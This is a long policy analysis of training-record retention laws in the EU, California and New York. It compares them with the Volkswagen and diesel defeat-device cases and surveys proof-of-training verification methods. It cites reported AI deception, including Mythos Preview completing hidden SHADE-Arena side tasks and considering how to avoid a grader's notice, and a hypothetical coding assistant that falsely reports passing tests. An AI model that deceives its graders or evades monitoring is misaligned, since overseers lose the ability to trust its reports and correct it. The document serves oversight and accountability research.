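California regulates training data and catastrophic risk separately. Its data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that is publicly available to Californians. It requires the developer to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website, covering twelve topics, according to the court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics are:

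- the datasets' sources or owners, and how they serve the system's purpose;
- the number and the types of data points;
- whether the data is under copyright or another intellectual-property right, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate information about consumers;
- how the developer cleaned or processed it;
- when the developer collected it and first used it;
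- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers post-training data. For a labelled dataset, the developer must describe the types of labels. For the coding assistant, "preference ratings of code" would probably be enough. The date of first use is more helpful, because it could show whether a dataset was in use before a behaviour appeared. But the law does not require developers to keep the datasets, and it does not cover reward models, graders or checkpoints. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator might learn a dataset's source and collection period from a summary, but could not look up a particular drawing. A customer trying to trace a false report would have the same difficulty.

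The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, but the bill does not require developers to keep records of post-training.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. A developer may redact trade secrets from these documents if it keeps the unredacted information for five years. That retention duty covers only the redacted information. Rater labels would not normally appear in a published framework, so the developer could delete them.

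SB 53 also refers to deception more directly than the other laws do. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. One kind of incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. To count, the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

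This wording applies to what the model did, whatever the cause. A model that hid a dangerous action from its developer's monitors could meet it even if no score had ever rewarded hiding. But a model that training had selected for deceiving its graders might not meet it if, for example, it only reported falsely that software tests had passed, which creates no catastrophic risk. Because of the exception for evaluations, some of the best-documented cases would not be reportable, such as the side tasks that Mythos Preview completed undetected in SHADE-Arena.

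Deception during ordinary training is harder to classify. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had considered how to keep a grader from noticing certain actions. Such an episode could be reportable if the risk were high enough, because training is not an evaluation designed to elicit deception and a grader might count as part of a developer's monitoring. The report to the state would need only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer could still discard the episode logs.

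SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer assures the public that training gave its model no incentive to hide dangerous abilities, but has kept no grader logs, the attorney general would find it hard to prove the statement false.

### New York's lost duty to keep test records

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, came closer to a useful record-keeping rule. According to the National Law Review, developers would have had to record and retain information on the specific tests they used to assess a model, in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. An early State Senate text also required them to keep an unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as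 the model was in use plus five years.

Hochul had signed on the understanding that lawmakers would change the law, and they did so before it took effect. The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaces the entire original article. The new transparency section does not require developers to keep test records. Its only retention rule, which matches California's, requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from a published document. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments also removed a requirement for an annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

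The loss matters less for a finding about how a model was selected than it may seem. The original duty applied to tests of the model, so developers could still have deleted their labels and reward models. But with repeatable tests, an adjudicator could have shown one element, that the model had changed, by running the same test on two checkpoints, if the developer still had both.

New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's wording on deceptive techniques but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which Cooley notes may include further reporting or publication requirements. California gave its agency no similar power. New York could therefore require more information about training without another vote in the legislature, although a power over reporting and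 publication might not cover rules on keeping raw records.

### The laws compared with the five kinds of record

The table shows what each law requires for the five kinds of record. "Described" means the developer can meet the duty with a written account and delete the record itself.

| Provision | Rater labels and reasons | Reward-model versions | Environment and grader code | Checkpoints | Data provenance |
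|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 53 and the Code's form (10 years) | Annotation methods described | Aim of training described | Training methods described | Hash of the released model in some cases | Types of source ticked, selection described |
| Code's Safety and Security chapter (mostly 10 years) | None | None | Graders used in evaluations described | Versions on the market described | High-level description |
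| AI Act Annex IV, high-risk systems (10 years, not yet in force) | Labelling procedures described | Aim of the system described | Signed logs from testing the system | Changes described | Sources and selection described |
| California AB 2013 (no retention period) | Types of label described | None | None | None | Public summary |
| California SB 53 (5 years for redacted text) | None | None | None | None | None |
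| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 (5 years for redacted text) | None | None | None | None | None |

Data provenance is the best-covered type of training record, largely because lawmakers were concerned about copyright, privacy and bias. But the laws require provenance records only at the level of whole datasets. Such summaries would not have revealed the source of the habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI traced through its training data, because the habit came from particular outputs that had scored well and then reappeared as training examples.

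Documentation duties cover reward models and graders least. A European provider has to explain what it was trying to optimise, and an American developer doesn't have to explain even that. An adjudicator would need records of the reward models and graders to establish the second element of a selection-history finding, that the output scored higher because it was misleading.

### Proposals in Congress

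Members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The full title of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the "Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act". The July text treats a developer's safety measures as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because that standard concerns what a model might do, evidence about its training would be relevant only as a clue to its future behaviour. According to Transformer, the revised bill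 sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would be a good time for the regulator to ask for records, because the developer would need its approval and would still have most of the training data. To learn anything about selection, the regulator would have to ask for the labels and graders, not only test the finished model.

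The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator present during training could examine the grader code and episode logs before anyone deleted them, an advantage over the European system, in which requests may arrive years later. But the evaluator's notes would not replace the records, because an adjudicator might later want to rescore an episode the evaluator never looked at. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

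An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is more specific about the materials. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their underlying code, training data and model weights on request, according to a summary in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. If the department read these terms broadly, training data could include rater labels, and underlying code could include graders. As with the Commission's powers, a right to request the materials would be of little use if developers had no duty to keep them.

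### Trade secrets, cost and security

Developers have argued most forcefully against these laws in the dispute over AB 2013. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, days before the law took effect. In its complaint, quoted in National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), xAI argues that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies train their models. xAI had spent heavily on finding good data for its chatbot, Grok, and says its choice of datasets is valuable because rivals do not know it. It argues that forcing it to publish this information takes its property without compensation, which violates the US Constitution. xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, and that consumers care about how well a product works rather than how it was trained.

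In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the ruling concerned emergency relief and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision ten days later.

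Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California told the appeals court the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, which works on free speech, argues that the public cannot make informed choices without transparency laws because large developers control nearly all the information about how their systems work. Other companies seem able to comply with the law. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, a policy group that opposes xAI's position, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to do so.

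The trade-secret objection would be much stronger against publishing the records needed to show what a model was selected for than against publishing a summary of its datasets. The weight of every reward signal and the code of thousands of environments reveal far more than a summary, and competitors could copy them directly. OpenAI would not disclose even how much computing it had used for training with rewards when it published its analysis of the grading error.

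But a law could require developers to keep records without requiring them to publish them. A developer could show its labels and grader code only to an adjudicator bound to keep them secret. Article 53 already applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to trade secrets in the documentation. California and New York let developers redact their published documents if they keep the originals, and carmakers give regulators confidential documentation of their emissions software. xAI's argument about compelled speech would have little force against such a rule, since the developer would not have to tell the public anything. Its argument about property would depend on how likely the adjudicator was to leak the secrets.

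The cost of storage is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Storing the 134 terabytes of selected checkpoints for a trillion-weight model and 40 terabytes of reasoning text would cost about $42,000 a year at $20 per terabyte a month. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $500 million in revenue at which California's stricter duties begin. Staff time would cost more, particularly for removing personal details from raters' comments and obtaining records from contractors. These costs could be serious for a small developer. The Code already lets smaller companies provide less detail in their Model Reports, and a retention rule could have a similar exception.

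The security objection to keeping checkpoints is harder to answer. Every stored checkpoint is another copy that someone could steal, and one from the last days of training may be nearly as useful to a thief as the released model. The Code itself gives developers a reason to delete old copies, because signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, unless a more capable model's weights are publicly downloadable. European data-protection law also limits how long a company may keep personal data, such as users' conversations and raters' comments.

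A developer could reduce the risk of theft by encrypting old checkpoints and storing them offline, since it would rarely need them. It could also keep far more labels and grader logs than weights, because a thief could not use them to run a competing model. If a checkpoint were still too dangerous to keep, the developer would have to delete it before anyone knew whether it would matter in a dispute.

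## Vehicle emissions law: records for software that behaves differently under test

Carmakers, unlike AI developers, have to explain their software to an authority before they can sell the cars that use it. American regulators already required this when Volkswagen began selling diesel cars whose software cheated emissions tests. The EU added its own record-keeping duty in 2016, the year after the cheating became public. The Volkswagen case shows how much evidence it took to prove that a company had built a product to mislead its testers, and the EU duty is a possible model for AI training records.

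### Proving that Volkswagen cheated

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realised that the engine could not both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, and attract enough customers. In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that engineers wrote software to recognise the official test, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. During the test, the software ran the engine in a mode that met the limits. On the road it used another mode, in which NOx emissions were sometimes 35 times the US standard.

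By 2012 parts in some Volkswagen cars were failing, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update improved the cars.

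The first public evidence came in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found that two Volkswagen cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted NOx on the road. The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently outside the test, but not why, and Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. Regulators ran more tests, asked increasingly detailed questions and threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee, against instructions, told California's regulator that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers. A supervisor admitted the cheating two weeks later.

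Internal documents and testimony then established intent. In a May 2006 email, an engineer warned colleagues that a software function borrowed from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was purely a way to beat the test. That November, a supervisor heard what the new software did, approved it, and told staff, in effect, not to get caught. The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* reports that the statement of facts draws heavily on an investigation Volkswagen commissioned from a law firm. Employees had deleted thousands of documents, but the company recovered many. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

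### What counts as a defeat device

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a certificate. The application must describe and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any element of the design that senses a condition such as temperature, speed or gear in order to change how the emission controls work. Such devices are often legitimate. For example, an engine may need different settings in extreme cold. A device is an illegal "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in normal driving and no exception applies. The exceptions cover conditions that the official test substantially includes, protection of the vehicle against damage or accident, and starting the engine.

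This duty did not expose the fraud, because Volkswagen described its technology to regulators in detail but left out the software that detected tests. But it did simplify the regulators' task, because a regulator can establish that a device is missing from an application before anyone agrees what the device was for. In November 2015, Audi admitted that its larger diesel engines contained at least three auxiliary devices missing from its applications. It conceded at the time that one was a defeat device, and eight months later that parts of two were.

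The EU's ban uses almost the same definition, which the Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted in December 2020, in case C-693/18. According to the court, an expert in a French criminal investigation had found that a manufacturer's cars could detect the phases of the approval test. The court ruled that a device is a defeat device if it detects any feature of the approval procedure in order to improve the emission controls during that procedure and so obtain approval, even if the improvement sometimes occurs in normal use. It repeated this in a 2021 order on identical questions.

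The court also read the exception for engine protection narrowly. Preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up does not justify a defeat device, according to Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021). Agence Europe's *Dieselgate CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge* reports a later ruling that the device must be strictly necessary to avoid immediate risks of damage or accident.

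### Inferring purpose without a confession

An English case is closer to what an adjudicator would face with an AI model, because the judge had to decide what software was for without an admission. About 1.6 million car owners sued Mercedes, Ford and other manufacturers, alleging some 40 defeat devices. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, rejected most of the allegations. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses that feature. Showing that the controls worked less well outside the test was not enough.

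Cockerill found two devices that met this standard. One, in a Mercedes model, kept the engine's coolant at 70°C when it would otherwise have reached 95°C, which should reduce NOx. It worked only within certain limits, including an outside temperature of 15 to 35°C, and a timer switched it off. The official test lasted 1,180 seconds at 20 to 30°C. The timer ran for 1,600 seconds after a start at 20°C, seven minutes longer than the test, and for about 1,300 seconds after a start at 30°C, two minutes longer than the test.

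Mercedes argued that the device responded to the same conditions in the same way on the road and in the laboratory. Cockerill accepted that it sometimes operated on the road, but found that the limits and the timer together came close to matching the test, and that the road tests showed little use of the device. According to Constable (2026), the judge at the next stage of the case, Cockerill also relied on the lack of a credible explanation from Mercedes' expert, the limited documents, and the findings of Germany's vehicle authority, whose recall order a German court had annulled in 2025. Mercedes had disclosed more than 670,000 documents, at a cost it put at £7 million, but a short explanation of the timer, written when engineers chose it, might have been more useful.

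The other device, in some Peugeot and Citroën cars, split the injection of fuel into two parts. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But its settings coincided with the most demanding phase of the test, and it ran for one second in a road test. She concluded that it was designed to give the greatest benefit in the test, and ruled against it despite its main purpose.

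The parties had to restore old versions of the software in sample cars and test them in the laboratory and on the road, because reading the software was not enough to decide the case. According to the summary, analysis on paper will usually be insufficient to prove that a device made emission controls less effective. AI developers would likewise need to keep old checkpoints so that they could be tested. In August 2026 the claimants were seeking permission to appeal, and Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports their lawyers' view that the ruling is much narrower than the law elsewhere in Europe.

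### The extended documentation package

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017) distinguishes between two kinds of emission strategy. A base strategy operates across the car's range of speeds and loads. An auxiliary strategy replaces or modifies the base strategy for a specific purpose and only while specific conditions last.

Regulation 2016/646 first required makers of cars and vans to declare their auxiliary emission strategies. They do this in an extended documentation package, which covers every adjustment to the emission controls, the reasons for it and its effect on emissions in real driving, according to ClientEarth's *European Commission legal analysis on the obligation to disclose to the public*. The national authority that approves the vehicle uses the package to check for defeat devices.

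A 2018 amendment to the regulation changed who keeps the package. The European Commission's *Note on Access to Information on Emissions* explains that the approval authority must identify and date the package and keep it for at least ten years after approval. The amendment also set a common format and removed a clause that made the package confidential. Some governments objected that the packages might contain trade secrets.

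The Commission was concerned that the clause could require authorities to refuse every request for the packages, which would breach an international convention on access to environmental information. Now that the clause has been removed, authorities decide case by case. They can still refuse a request to protect commercial secrets, after weighing the public interest in disclosure.

The arrangement may come to protect manufacturers more. A European Commission draft annex for Euro 7, the next set of emission standards, would keep the package "strictly confidential" and let an authority leave it with the manufacturer. The authority would then depend on the company it supervises to keep the evidence safe, which would remove much of the benefit of a deposit.

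A court can also end confidentiality. Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings* reports that, before the English trial, Constable found "no proper justification" for hiding the settings of the manufacturers' emission controls in the parties' written cases. In an earlier dispute in the litigation, manufacturers kept some technical details secret, mainly because the public did not need them to understand the trial. An AI developer that deposited its grader code could expect similar protection for irrelevant details, but not for the code at the centre of a case.

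### An equivalent for AI training

A similar package for an AI model could have an entry for each reward signal and grader. The entry would state when the developer used it, what the score is meant to measure, what the evaluator can see, and why any gap between what is measured and what is seen is acceptable. For the hypothetical coding assistant, the entry might read: "Raters score the code and the closing message. They do not see the command log, because reading it would take too long." An official could then ask how the raters would notice a false report that tests had passed.

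This would be much more specific than the description of training that the EU's AI Act requires, and it would date from before any dispute. If a grader turned out to be missing from the package, the developer would have to explain the omission, as Audi did.

The package would be most effective if the developer needed approval to release its model. Volkswagen's employees misled regulators for more than a year after the road measurements, and the company admitted the deception only when approval for the next year's cars was at risk. No AI law now in force in the EU, California or New York requires such approval before a model is released.

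A complete package would be harder to write for a model than for a car. A run like General Reasoning's has hundreds of fixes, so a justification for every version would become a formality. A developer could instead write a justification for each type of grader and for any change that affects the information available to the grader, and record the rest automatically.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

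Someone wrote the code that checked the steering wheel in Volkswagen's cars, and another engineer could find that code and see what it did. A trained model contains no comparable instruction. Its tendency to report false test results comes from many small updates to billions of weights, and perhaps nobody at the company wanted it or knew about it. There may be no equivalent of the 2006 email. If the law required proof that the developer intended to mislead its evaluators, most of these cases would fail.

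On the functional account of deception, past scores take the place of the engineer's intention. An adjudicator could begin as Cockerill did, by checking how closely the behaviour matches what the evaluator cannot see. Suppose the coding assistant attempts 1,000 tasks whose tests cannot run. It reports false results on 310 when told a reviewer will see only its closing message, and on 20 when told the reviewer will also read the command log. That would be strong evidence that the false reporting depends on whether the reviewer could detect it.

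The cause would still be harder to infer than it was for the Mercedes timer. Somebody chose the timer's settings, so their close match with the test needed explaining. A model might have learned to be more careful around reviewers from ordinary text about people at work, even if no score rewarded false reports. Only the training records, or a rerun with corrected scores, could rule that out.

Defeat-device law covers products that behave better when tested than when used, so it would also miss a central kind of case. An assistant rewarded for fooling its raters might report false results on 310 tasks whatever it was told about the reviewer, because training had made the habit general. Comparing its behavior in testing and in use, which is how the Volkswagen investigation started, would show no difference.

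The authority would also have more trouble checking an AI developer's package. The software a carmaker describes is in every car it sells, so an inspector can buy a car, read its software and compare it with the package. A grader is not part of the released model, so the developer could deposit a description of a grader it had never used, and the model's final weights would not reveal the substitution.

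## Proofs of how a model was trained

An adjudicator who receives a developer's training records has to decide whether they are genuine and complete. Hashes can show that nobody has altered a file since it was hashed, but a developer can hash a false log as easily as a true one. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) adds that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a matching hash does not show whether a checkpoint came from the procedure described in its paperwork.

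Since 2021, researchers have worked on ways for an outsider, called the verifier, to test a training log against the model it describes. Most of their methods apply to training on a fixed dataset, which is easier to check than training with rewards.

### Rerunning segments of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a developer keep four kinds of record during training: the model's weights at intervals, the data used between one saved state and the next, signatures of that data, and details such as the settings and the optimiser. The verifier chooses a segment, loads the checkpoint from its start, trains it on the listed data and compares the result with the checkpoint from its end. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log as

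d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the checkpoint at the start of segment i, xᵢ is the segment's data, g is the training procedure, and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε allows for small differences between honest runs.

One purpose of the scheme was to settle who owns a model. A thief who copied the finished weights would have no training log, and faking one was supposed to cost more than honest training. But a developer accused of rewarding deception has already paid for the training and might spend a great deal more to hide what happened.

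The original scheme soon proved vulnerable. A forger could choose "random" starting weights that were already close to the finished model, or add noise to the data so that each update moved the weights in the direction the forger wanted. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one of the papers on its weaknesses.

### How many segments to check

A verifier who reran everything would spend as much as the developer did, so practical schemes rely on random samples. If the developer forged a share f of the segments and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one forgery is

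1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are forged, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. Each check has a 99% chance of picking a genuine segment, so the chance of missing every forgery is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The length of the run hardly matters as long as it has far more than 300 segments. In a run of 100,000 segments, the verifier would repeat only 0.3% of the training.

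This calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every forged segment it checks. If the test catches a forgery only half the time, the probability falls to 78%, and the verifier needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. If the forger knows how to pass the test every time, no number of checks will help. The verifier must also choose the segments after the developer has handed over the log or its hashes. Otherwise the developer could limit its forgeries to segments it knew the verifier would skip.

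Rare events are hard to find with random checks. In Redwood Research's hypothetical case, a grader penalised mentions of an unintended goal in 1.5 of every 100,000 episodes. A verifier would need to check about 200,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one such penalty.

### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) wanted a test that a forger could not pass, even with more computing power than the original run used. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The protocol has four parts.

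1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data, then hashes the results together with a number of its choice. The outcome is a random seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data would produce a completely different order, so a forger cannot tailor the data to the weights.
2. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and flags unusual jumps.
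3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the model had supposedly just seen.
4. The verifier reruns suspicious segments, and some random ones.

The memory test depends on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. They measure the advantage as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

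Here d is a piece of training data and W is a checkpoint. M is higher for texts the model has memorised. If the transcript is true, M should on average peak at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on d. Testing 1% of the data was enough to show this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. The pattern became clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion weights, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

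The researchers considered four main ways to fake a transcript.

| Attack | What the developer does | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding what the second run learned before the join | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Interpolation | Fills the gap between two checkpoints with blends of them | The blends have not memorised the data listed for them |
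| Addition | Trains on extra data without listing it | A rerun of the affected segment, and sometimes a large change in the weights |
| Subtraction | Lists data that the model never saw | Too little memory of the listed data |

The tests in the first and third parts use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, assuming that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. That figure excludes the reruns, whose compute depends on how many segments the verifier repeats.

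The addition attack matters most to an adjudicator, because a developer hiding rewarded deception would leave the incriminating episodes out of its log even though the model had trained on them. The memory test cannot detect this, because the verifier doesn't know which missing data to test. A rerun would detect it if the verifier picked an affected segment, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would go undetected. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the memory test with their own method in *Training Witnesses* and found the memory test unreliable for detecting added data.

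### Why honest reruns differ

The tolerance ε is necessary because two honest runs rarely give exactly the same weights. GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, and then 1, gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, the format cannot represent the answer, −65,503, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0. In a slightly longer calculation, one model of NVIDIA GPU gave 0 and another gave 0.0020. Differences like this can build up over a long run.

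A forger can hide real changes among these differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, simulated a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer and pushes the updates in a direction of its choosing, keeping each push within the verifier's tolerance. The attack could change the model's predictions on chosen targets while barely changing its overall benchmark scores. It got past both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each. The sampling calculation fails in this situation because the verifier may check a forged segment and accept it.

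Su and colleagues propose a stricter test. It compares gradients, the raw directions in which the data pushes the weights, because later steps of the update can shrink the signs of tampering. It also examines the full spread of differences across the weights, since a single overall distance can hide a change to a few of them. They set the tolerance by repeating honest training on ten GPUs. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and checking added 14.3% to the computation required. The test does not cover attacks on the optimiser state.

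A strict test can also reject honest work. Su and colleagues report that this happened less than 0.5% of the time when the training setup stayed the same. Even at a rate of 0.5%, an audit of 300 honest segments would have a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An adjudicator should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to examine that segment closely, but not yet as proof of forgery.

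Badash and colleagues offer a way to remove part of the tolerance. They worked out how several NVIDIA GPUs order and round their additions, then wrote software that reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. It matched every result in their tests, including those for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The verifier has to know which GPU the developer used, and the developer must still fix other sources of variation, such as the order in which its software combines results. Ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs, so the method suits small samples.

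### Committing to records during training

A developer can make its records harder to forge later by sending hashes of them to an outsider during training. With a Merkle tree, one hash can cover many records. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. For a training step with 1,024 episodes, the developer deposits a single 32-byte hash. It can later prove that any one episode was in the set by revealing that episode and ten other hashes. The deposits for 10,000 steps would total about 320 kilobytes.

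The deposit establishes what the records contained and when, but they could still have been false from the start. Liu and Sharma's system therefore checks the training as it happens. For every update, it logs a hash of the data, a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the optimiser state. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so a later change would break the chain. It also replays a random 1% of the updates. The system made training a model with 2 billion weights take at most 19% longer. Assuming that replaying a false update always exposes it, the system would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 300 updates, but only a 1% chance of catching one that falsified a single update.

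The fast version of the system depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot copy or alter this program, but an adjudicator might not accept that assumption in a case against a company with many skilled engineers.

A developer could commit to a consistent log of training that never took place. To address this, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that an auditor attach its own device to the network cables between the developer's machines. The device would hash the traffic, and the developer's log would have to match the hashes. For a model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, mostly for making the GPUs give identical results every time. They have not built the system and expect a working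 demonstration to take about three years. The design covers pretraining but not training with rewards.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also favours network devices for collecting evidence. In its main plan, the verifier reruns random samples inside a facility with no outside connections, so that the developer's secrets cannot leak.

### Trusted chips and undeclared training

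A true log of one training run does not rule out another run that the developer never declared. Undeclared training after the logged run is easy to detect, because the last hash in the chain has to match the released weights, and further training would change those weights. But an undeclared run could have produced a different model whose outputs became training data for the released one.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips keep evidence of every large training run. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause, hash the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and save the hash. The developer would later have to produce a training transcript that accounted for the hash. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to look for tampering, because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features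 but would find it hard to hide the damage.

Shavit estimated that if there were 10 million chips worldwide, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Around 232 inspectors could do this, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs are harder to catch, and in Shavit's table a run the size of GPT-3's requires about 30 times as many inspections as one of roughly 10²⁵ operations. A short stage of post-training could therefore go unnoticed, even if it had a large effect on how honestly the model reported its work.

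*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a different check for undeclared training. A datacentre could prove, without revealing confidential information, that it was not training a frontier model. The proof relies on a property that frontier training lacks but the ordinary use of finished models has.

Some existing chips can also run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what ran, which is called attestation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe attestation as fast, but the verifier has to trust the chip maker and the design of the protected area. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI programs in such areas can still be open to attack. Rival countries may not trust each other's chip makers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would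 take six to ten years to develop and install.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) use such a proof to show that a developer correctly trained a particular model on a particular dataset. The developer commits to both, and the verifier then checks the proof without seeing either. This would answer many, but not all, trade-secret objections to disclosure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs do not hide the training procedure, which is often also secret.

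The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system from Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition model. Xia and colleagues put the current figure at two to four minutes per step for LoRA training on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove. They also list a faster system, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step.

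Liang and colleagues save time by having the developer prove how well a checkpoint predicts certain texts, instead of proving the training itself. The developer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens.

This method could support a before-and-after comparison of two checkpoints, though it cannot show how either was produced. The auditor could choose 1,000 transcripts in which the hypothetical coding assistant ran no tests, and ask the developer to prove what probability each checkpoint gave to the words "all tests pass". At 131 seconds each, the 2,000 proofs would take about three days, and the developer would not have to hand over either checkpoint.

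*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a particular version of a reward model gave a particular score, while keeping the model's weights private. However, the proof applies to a version of the reward model with simplified arithmetic, which agreed with the original on 93.5 to 99% of comparisons between pairs of outputs. In a dispute over an honest and a misleading answer with close scores, the simplified version might rank the two in the opposite order from the original.

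| Method | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and seed tests (Choi and colleagues) | Up to 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training compute, without reruns |
| Signed log with replays (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time |
| Gradient comparison (Su and colleagues) | Post-training of open models such as Qwen3 | 14.3% more computing |
| Hashes and network devices (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 405 billion weights, estimated | 2–10% of the training budget |
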